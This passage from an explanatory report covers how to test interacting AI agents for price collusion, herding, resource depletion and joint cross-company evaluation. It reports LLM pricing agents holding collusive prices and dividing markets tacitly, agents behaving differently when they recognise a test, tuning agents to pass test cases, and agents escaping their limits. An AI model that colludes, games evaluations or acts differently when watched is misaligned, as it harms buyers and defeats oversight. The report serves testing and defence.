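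Lee attributes the pattern to the models' opening prices. Gemini always started at $3.00 and Claude at $2.50, and both largely stopped adjusting after about 30 periods, so a market with Gemini tended to settle higher. This explanation is plausible, but none of the seven mixing effects remains statistically significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. Lee also used each vendor's cheapest model at the minimum reasoning setting, and stronger models could behave differently.

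In the market they shared, DeepSeek's agents charged about six cents less than Gemini's and earned more. Once prices had settled, a Gemini agent lowered its price only 22% of the time after a rival newly undercut it, so the high prices seem to depend more on inertia than on the threat of retaliation. A tester can check this by replacing one seller with a script that cuts its price to $1.50 and keeps it there. If the others stay at the monopoly price, the script's profit rises from $0.20 to $0.34, which suggests that a real competitor could break up the arrangement.

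### Doubts about the simulations

Some economists think much apparent collusion results from flaws in the experiments. Lee cites work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues, who argue that older algorithms may charge high prices only because they have not explored enough alternatives. An algorithm that stops trying low prices too early never learns that undercutting its competitors would be profitable.

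Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, give this view some support. In their market the products are identical, so the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms ended near the competitive price, but those that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to do so. At one price change a minute, that is between 69 days and 19 years. Someone who stopped a test after 10,000 periods could mistake slow learning for collusion, although the difference might not matter to buyers who had to wait years for competitive prices.

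The language models' results depended on how the researchers deployed the models. Agents that saw the raw history of both sellers' prices and chose a price every period could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 periods moved their prices towards the competitive level when they played against copies of themselves. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the harness controls what the model sees and how often it acts.

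Instructions against collusion have mixed results too. Keppo and colleagues found that such an instruction lowered the price set by two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to $1.04, close to cost. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Sellers can also collude by dividing the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites simulated companies that each specialised in different goods without communicating. A tester should therefore record which goods each seller sells, as well as the prices.

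### Evidence from petrol stations

Field data can show whether real customers pay more. In 2024, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu published a study of German petrol stations that had adopted pricing software. Lee reports that the study found higher margins in local markets with two stations after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had. Keppo and colleagues summarise the finding more generally, saying that margins rose only when all local competitors adopted the software.

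Software that merely forecast demand better should have helped a station even if its rival did not use it, so the result suggests that the increase came from the two programs interacting. The increase also occurred in a market with real drivers, changing fuel costs and managers who could presumably override the software, and no simulation includes all of these.

But field data leave the mechanism unclear. The researchers could not rerun a town with different software, and stations that chose to adopt may have differed from those that did not. Margins alone also don't give a profit-gain index, which requires the competitive and monopoly profits as well. The study covers conventional pricing software, so it supports the general concern about interacting algorithms but provides little evidence about language models. Simulations and field data are most useful together, since only a simulation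 lets the tester change one seller and nothing else.

### Buyers that all switch at once

Buyers' agents can cause trouble when they all follow the same sensible rule at once. In one example, 100 buyers each order one docking station a day from one of two suppliers. Each supplier's price is $90 plus $0.20 for every order it receives that day. The agents see only the previous day's prices and choose whichever supplier was cheaper.

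Suppose the first supplier starts with 60 orders and the second with 40, so their prices are $102 and $98. The next day, all 100 agents choose the second supplier and push its price to $110. The first supplier now shows $90, so they all move back and pay $110 there. The agents keep switching indefinitely, although an even split would cost everyone $100. A test with one buyer would not reveal this problem, because a single order changes the price by only 20 cents.

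The swings shrink if the agents don't all react together. In the table, the agents that check prices on a given day are a random sample of each supplier's customers.

| Switching rule | Orders once the pattern repeats | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|
| All check daily and take the cheaper supplier | 100 and 0 | $110.00 |
| Half check each day | 67 and 33 | $101.11 |
| A fifth check each day | 56 and 44 | $100.12 |
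| All check daily, but each wants a different minimum saving, spread evenly from $0 to $20 | 52 and 48 | $100.02 |

The last rule works well only after a small disturbance. If the market starts at 80 and 20 orders, 36 agents keep switching back and forth, and the orders alternate between 68 and 32. If only a fifth of the agents also check each day, the swings stop from either starting point, because too few agents move at once to overshoot. A tester should therefore start the market from several levels of imbalance.

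Delay helps only if it differs between agents. If all 100 agents acted on prices from two days earlier, they would still crowd onto one supplier and stay there for two days at a time.

Agents built on the same model may well react the same way. Lee recorded 220 opening prices from Gemini agents and 220 from Claude agents, and within each model every price was identical. Choosing between suppliers is a different task, but the result shows that random variation in a model's output does not guarantee that its decisions will vary.

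### Using up a shared resource

Agents that draw on a common supply, such as the shared pool of credit in the earlier example, can exhaust it even if none of them takes much. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests for this using a lake of fish, a pasture or a river that factories pollute. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each simulation has five agents that use the same model and privately choose how much to take each month. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the agents can discuss the resource between harvests.

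In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents harvest from a pool that holds up to 100 units. After each harvest, the remaining units double, up to that limit. The pool collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a run lasts at most 12 rounds. Five agents can therefore take 10 units each every round without depleting the pool, because the remaining 50 units grow back to 100.

If each of the five agents takes 11 units instead, the pool goes from 100 to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth harvest empties it. The group collects 195 units in total, compared with at least 600 if each agent had kept to 10. One agent that takes 15 while the others take 10 has the same effect. A group of two, three or four agents can take 11 each without harming the pool, so a tester who tried only groups of up to four would miss the problem.

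*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original GovSim study sustained the shared resource. The others failed mostly because they could not work out the long-term consequences of what they took. More capable models are not necessarily safer to share a resource with. The paper cites a related experiment in which models built for reasoning contributed less to the common good and avoided paying to punish those who took advantage.

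Letting agents make rules helps a group survive in some conditions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents fishing a lake could fine excessive catches, transfer resources or expel a member. When fish were abundant, the share of runs in which all five survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with these powers. When the lake could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared.

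That second result shows why a tester must first check that success was possible. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) does this for a shared energy supply by calculating whether a planner controlling all the agents could have sustained it. If the planner could not, the supply itself caused the failure, and better agents would not have prevented it.

### Running a market test

The tester should raise the number of agents in small steps, such as two, three, four, five, ten and twenty, because a failure can appear between one step and the next. The tester should also recalculate the competitive and monopoly prices at every step. For a shared resource, the tester should run one series with a fixed pool and one with a pool that grows with the number of agents. If the agents fail only with the fixed pool, they are probably not adjusting to scarcity. If they fail in both series, the larger group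 itself may be making coordination harder.

Markets that mix models need separate tests, because averaging the results of single-model markets does not reliably predict how a mixed market will behave. Four models can make up a market of four agents in 35 ways and a market of ten in 286, so a company cannot try every mix. It can start with each model alone, an equal mix, and the mix it expects in its own market. It can then replace one agent at a time in whichever of these markets does worst.

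Each run must be long enough for late changes to appear. In Lee's 300-period pilot, the markets that settled did so within 200 periods. Keppo and colleagues ended a run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, so they could not see whether a price war followed. But longer runs do not replace more runs, because the periods within one run resemble each other. In Lee's two batches of ten runs, mixing Gemini and GPT lowered the index by 0.30 in one batch and raised it by 0.43 in the other.

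To find herding, the tester should measure how strongly the agents' actions correlate. If *n* agents each switch supplier with probability *p* on a given day, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the number that switch has a variance of

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Suppose 100 agents each have a 10% chance of switching on any given day. If they decide independently, the number that switch per day has a standard deviation of 3. A correlation of only 0.1 between any two agents' decisions raises it to 9.9. In a test of two agents, the same correlation would raise the chance that both switch on the same day from 1% to 1.9%. Over 200 days, that is about four days instead of two, a difference a tester could easily put down to chance.

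The tester can find the source of the correlation by replaying one recorded price history to each agent separately. If the agents still switch on the same days, they are reacting to the prices in the same way, perhaps because they share a model or similar instructions. Using different models or staggering when the agents check prices may then help. If they switch together only in the live market, their own orders are probably moving the prices they all follow, and the tester should look for a change to the market itself, such as having suppliers publish their remaining capacity along with their prices.

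## Running a test between companies that keep their systems private

The tests described so far are easiest for someone who can run both agents. When a buyer and an outside supplier keep their systems private, neither can run both agents. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap, where no single company can evaluate the combined system because each can inspect only its own part.

A company can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, but Reid and colleagues consider this less valid than a joint test because the results depend on the company's assumptions about how other companies built theirs.

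### Four ways to arrange the test

| Arrangement | Realism | Secrecy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated counterparts | Low to medium | Complete, since nothing leaves the company | Low, and nobody else has to agree |
| Trial between two companies | High for that pair | Each company sees the other agent's messages | Moderate for one partner, high for many |
| Neutral host | High for the agents that take part | The host sees a lot, the other companies little | High to set up, low for each extra pairing |
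| Marketplace that tests before entry | High, if it tests newcomers against members' real agents | The marketplace sees every newcomer's results | Moderate for each newcomer, high for the marketplace |

A two-company trial makes sense for a buyer with one main supplier. With ten buyers and ten suppliers, covering every pairing would take 100 trials, each with its own contract and technical connection. A neutral host needs only 20 connections, although it still has to run all 100 pairings. It can also deal with incompatible protocols in one place. LeMagIT's *Agents IA* points out that the main agent protocols are built on different assumptions and do not connect to each other directly, so companies have to build bridges between them. A bridge can introduce faults, so the host should use the one the companies will use in deployment.

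A marketplace can require joint tests, which Reid and colleagues recommend for agents that share a set of rules. Without a requirement, vendors with weak agents can stay away. But a marketplace that takes a commission on each sale earns more when agents agree often and at high prices, so it has a reason to be lenient with buyers' agents that overpay. It could let an independent host run the test, or at least publish the pass marks.

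### Plugtests and Connectathons

Other industries have used neutral hosts for decades. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, runs events called Plugtests, where companies connect their products to test whether their implementations of a standard work together. Participants accept confidentiality rules and agree on a test plan beforehand. ETSI schedules them in pairs, and each pair runs the planned tests and records whether each one worked, failed or did not apply. ETSI can then publish totals without revealing whose product failed. The people who maintain the standard learn which passages the companies interpreted differently.

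Connectathons do the same for medical software. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which organises them, first has companies try their products against IHE's test tools. At the event, each product exchanges records of invented patients with other companies' products, typically three for each function. Monitors independent of the vendors check the messages and logs before accepting a result. IHE publishes only the successes, so a vendor can bring an unfinished product without damaging its reputation.

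Pass rates from such events are easy to misread. Suppose the plan for testing two products together has 100 tests, of which 60 pass, 3 fail and 37 do not apply. The products passed 95% of the tests that ran but only 60% of those planned. Engineers also repair products during the event and try again, so the final rate measures how well the products work after expert repairs.

The test plans, confidentiality rules and independent monitors would work equally well for AI agents, but the rule for deciding a pass would not. Ordinary interface software behaves much the same way every time, so one success with each of three partners is good evidence that it works. But an agent that fails in 30% of negotiations still has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of succeeding with all three partners if it negotiates once with each.

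Repairs and retries make this worse. If an agent fails half the time and gets three attempts with each of three partners, its chance of passing with all of them is (1 − 0.5³)³ ≈ 67%. An engineer who changed something between attempts might believe the change had worked when the agent was only lucky. The host therefore has to start a new set of runs after every repair and ignore the old ones.

Companies at a Plugtest also share the goal of a working connection, and the standard usually defines what counts as one. A buyer and a seller want different prices, so they have less reason to help each other diagnose a problem.

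### Scenarios and pass marks

For the docking stations, the buyer and the supplier would first agree on the kinds of order to test, such as a repeat order, an urgent order and one with two delivery addresses. The host would then write the individual cases, so neither company would see them before the test.

Before the first run, the companies also agree on shared limits for breaches, mismatched records and lost surplus. For each limit, they have to set both the number of runs and the number of failures allowed, because these numbers determine who bears the risk of misleading results due to chance.

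Suppose the companies want 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of negotiations end in a breach.

| Rule | Chance that a pair with a true breach rate of 0.2% fails the test |
|---|---|
| 300 runs, no breaches allowed | 45% |
| 473 runs, one breach allowed | 24% |

Both rules give the required confidence, but the shorter test rejects a good pair almost half the time. Vendors will therefore prefer longer tests that tolerate a few failures, while whoever pays for the runs will prefer shorter ones. They should agree on a rule before anyone knows the results.

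### Connecting the agents without exposing them

A sealed interface carries an agent's messages and binding actions to its counterpart but reveals nothing else about the agent. A vendor can connect in either of two ways:

- **From its own servers.** The vendor's instructions and software never leave its control. But the vendor can read every message the counterpart sends, and could change its agent halfway through the test or have a person answer for it.
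- **As a sealed package on the host's machines.** The vendor can no longer interfere or collect messages, but it has to trust the host with its software. If the agent uses a commercial model, the package also needs a connection to the model's provider, which will see the conversation.

The vendors' own servers are probably good enough for a first trial between companies that know each other. A marketplace that grants or refuses entry has more reason to require the sealed package.

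The host keeps each agent's brief from the other side. The price limits in the briefs should be invented and change from run to run. *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), by the IT services company Cognizant, describes a demonstration in which a traveller's agent books a hotel room. The software restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking to guard against the kind of probing described earlier. A joint test can't rely on that limit because it repeats negotiations hundreds of times by design. If the buyer used its real $120 ceiling throughout, the supplier could probably infer it from the highest price the buyer accepted.

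The host also needs a plan for an agent that escapes its limits. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that US agencies wrote for developers of frontier models to handle incidents during AI training and evaluation. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down and confirming containment before the agents resume work. A host with several vendors' agents also has to decide in advance which vendors to notify, since one vendor's agent may have reached another's system.

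### Recording what took part

A test result applies only to the versions that took part, so each vendor should record its model version, instructions, harness, tools, settings and stored memory. The host should record the version of the environment, the protocol and any bridge.

A vendor can commit to a version without revealing it. Before the test, it computes a hash of its files and gives the hash to the host. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the files. If a dispute arises, the vendor shows the files to an arbitrator, who computes the hash again and compares the two. The vendor should add a random string to the files before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone who guessed the contents of a short file could confirm the guess by computing its hash.

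The hash does not cover a model that runs on another company's servers, and that company might change the model without renaming it. The hash also doesn't prove that the vendor deployed the files it tested. Rerunning a few fixed cases, as described earlier, can reveal such changes after deployment too.

### Sharing results and assigning faults

Both companies should receive the results they agreed to share, such as the agreement rate, the number of breaches and the surplus realised. Each can also receive its own agent's log and its own share of the surplus. The host keeps the full transcripts for a fixed period and gives both companies the relevant messages from any failed run.

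To find the source of a failure, the host can use the replacement diagnostic described earlier, with a reference buyer and a reference seller of its own. The companies never have to exchange agents. There are five possible results, and the agreement should state what follows from each:

| Source of the failure | Who acts |
|---|---|
| The buyer's agent | The buyer's vendor repairs it |
| The supplier's agent | The supplier's vendor repairs it |
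| The pairing | The side with the cheaper reliable fix makes it, and both share the cost |
| The shared rules | Both companies amend the rules |
| The test environment | The host repairs it and repeats the affected runs |

Vendors are likely to argue most over failures that arise from a particular pairing of agents, because each vendor can show that its own agent works with others. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies name arbitrators and agree on standards of evidence in advance. They suggest this for disputes over live deals, but it would also suit disputes over test results.

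### When to test again

A pair of agents changes whenever either agent does, so it changes more often than either one alone. If the buyer's agent changes every 30 days on average and the supplier's every 20, at unrelated times, the pair changes once every 12 days on average (1/30 + 1/20 = 1/12 changes a day). Few companies could run a full test that often, so the amount of testing should depend on what changed.

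| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Full test |
| New bargaining instructions | Full test |
| Minor change to other instructions | Short test |
| New tool or data source | Short test, plus every scenario that uses it |
| New protocol version or bridge | Interoperability checks, then the short test |
| New price limit within the range already tested | None |

The short test could consist of 60 runs, followed by a full test if two or more of them end in a breach. If the breach rate has risen from 1% to 5%, this rule has an 81% chance of triggering a full test. If the rate is still 1%, the chance is 12%. Smaller increases can easily go unnoticed, so the companies should also run a full test at regular intervals, perhaps every three months.

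Each company has to tell the other when its agent changes and which row of the table applies. Neither company has to describe the change further.

Marketplaces face a larger version of this problem. If 50 members each update their agent once a month and the marketplace tests every update against the other 49 agents, it must run 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairings a month. Testing each update against a panel of eight varied agents takes only 400 pairings. But these tests would miss a failure that occurs only with an agent outside the panel, so the marketplace should also test each agent with the partners it trades with most.

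### Vendors' objections

Vendors will tune their agents to the test. Fixing faults that the test exposes improves an agent, but a vendor may also tune its agent to pass the particular cases. Hiding the cases prevents this at first, though a vendor that can retake the test learns a little about them each time. Repeated attempts also make it easier to pass by luck. A bad agent with a 20% chance of passing each attempt has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five. The host should limit the number of attempts, publish how many each agent needed, and replace some of the hidden cases after every round.

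An independent host can also keep its test plans secret from the vendors. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an arrangement between Lucid Computing, which sells systems that monitor AI hardware, and a government-funded institute. The institute writes the test plan, and Lucid does not see it in advance. Before testing, the two agree on a publication protocol that covers negative results. The test concerns hardware and the account is Lucid's own, but the same division of roles would work for a joint test of agents.

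Reid and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The tester changes one statement in the agent's instructions, for example from "you are being evaluated" to "this is production", and nothing else. They propose this for detecting agents that might collude in secret, but a host could use the same method to compare breach rates.

A joint test can reveal some of a company's bargaining strategy. A supplier that sees 300 negotiations can learn when the buyer's agent usually concedes, even if every price limit was invented. It would learn the same thing from 300 real orders, but the test is quicker and free. Sealed packages reduce the problem because the supplier never receives the messages. If the supplier insists on using its own servers, the buyer can do most of its testing against the host's stand-ins and save the real agent for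 a few hundred runs.

Some facts about an agent are not worth keeping secret. If a buyer's agent always gives in after the fourth refusal, suppliers will eventually discover this, and the buyer would do better to find out first. A company has a stronger reason to hide its real price limit or its alternative suppliers, but a joint test can be run without revealing either.

**Rivals that test together may break competition law.** In many countries, including the US and EU members, it can be illegal for competitors to exchange information such as planned prices, even if they don't agree to charge the same. A trial between a buyer and its supplier is less of a concern because they are not normally rivals. When several suppliers use one host, the host should invent the goods, costs and prices, and show each supplier only its own results.

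Even averages can reveal too much. If the host tells three suppliers that their agents' average price was $104, a supplier whose own average was $110 can work out that the other two averaged (3 × 104 − 110) ÷ 2 = $101. This does little harm if the goods are invented, but it would be a serious leak if the agents used real price lists.

Rival suppliers should also avoid jointly setting a pass mark for prices, since a competition authority could mistake this for an agreement on prices. This matters especially in tests for tacit collusion, where the sellers would benefit from a lenient mark. The host or the marketplace can set the pass mark instead. A marketplace should offer the same test to every newcomer, or a rejected vendor could claim that the members were using the test to keep out competition. These precautions reduce the legal risk but do not remove it, so the companies need legal advice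 before they start.

### What exists now

Most public programmes for AI agents deal with connection and security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), adds that NIST is developing security evaluations to guide protocol design and help consumers compare products. Neither page announces a test of how different vendors' agents behave together.

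*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published in October 2026, sets out ten principles for identifying agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and temporary access that its operator can withdraw. It should also leave a record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide. A host could use the principles to check who entered an agent and what it did, but not how well it bargains.

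NIST also has a programme that addresses tuning. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the AI Technology Evaluation, introduced in July, grades models with exclusive data. It grades individual models, but a joint test could use the same approach for its hidden cases.

In a 2025 exercise, national AI safety institutes from several countries worked together to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks, partly to find out how to test in different languages. They did not test how agents from competing vendors deal with each other.

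The Open Agentic Web Challenge, which opened in Lisbon on 12 November 2026, invites developers to build websites with their own agents and connect them, with $13,000 in prizes. Cognizant encourages entrants to work on negotiation, identity and authorisation, and provides its hotel-booking software, an arbiter of the kind described earlier, as a starting point. Its announcement describes a building contest, with no scored test of entrants' agents against each other. The Challenge should still produce more agents that can connect to each other, and some entrants may test how those agents bargain.

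The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, is preparing something much closer to a joint test. Its £49.8 million Scaling Trust programme supports tools for agents that must deal with others they cannot trust. ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an early project on whether such agents can design, negotiate and follow their own rules for dealing with each other.

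The programme's central test is the Arena. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) separates benchmarks, which an agent can take alone, from challenges, in which several agents interact live. In a challenge, each agent receives a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on leaking certain data. ARIA proposes to score the task and the policies separately, because an agent that never communicated would be secure but couldn't do its task. Other teams enter only to try to make the agents break their policies. The plan sets aside a provisional £250,000 in prizes each quarter, and £1 million for each season.

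The Arena would not host the agents or require a particular protocol or agent design, so entrants could keep their software private. ARIA expects attacks on the Arena, including theft of entrants' strategies and fake entrants on the leaderboard. Any neutral host should prepare for the same attacks, since a supplier could enter a second agent under another name to study a buyer.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust* now describes a more ambitious design, a physical site in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It first planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

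The Arena will test joint behaviour, but it may not suit a company that wants to check one planned pairing. The proposed scores rate each agent separately, so the organisers would need further measures to show how much surplus a pair lost or whether its deal harmed somebody else. ARIA also wants the transcripts to become public eventually, which would help researchers but discourage companies that want to keep their bargaining private. A company could enter its agent without its commercial instructions, but it would then learn little about the agent it actually deploys.
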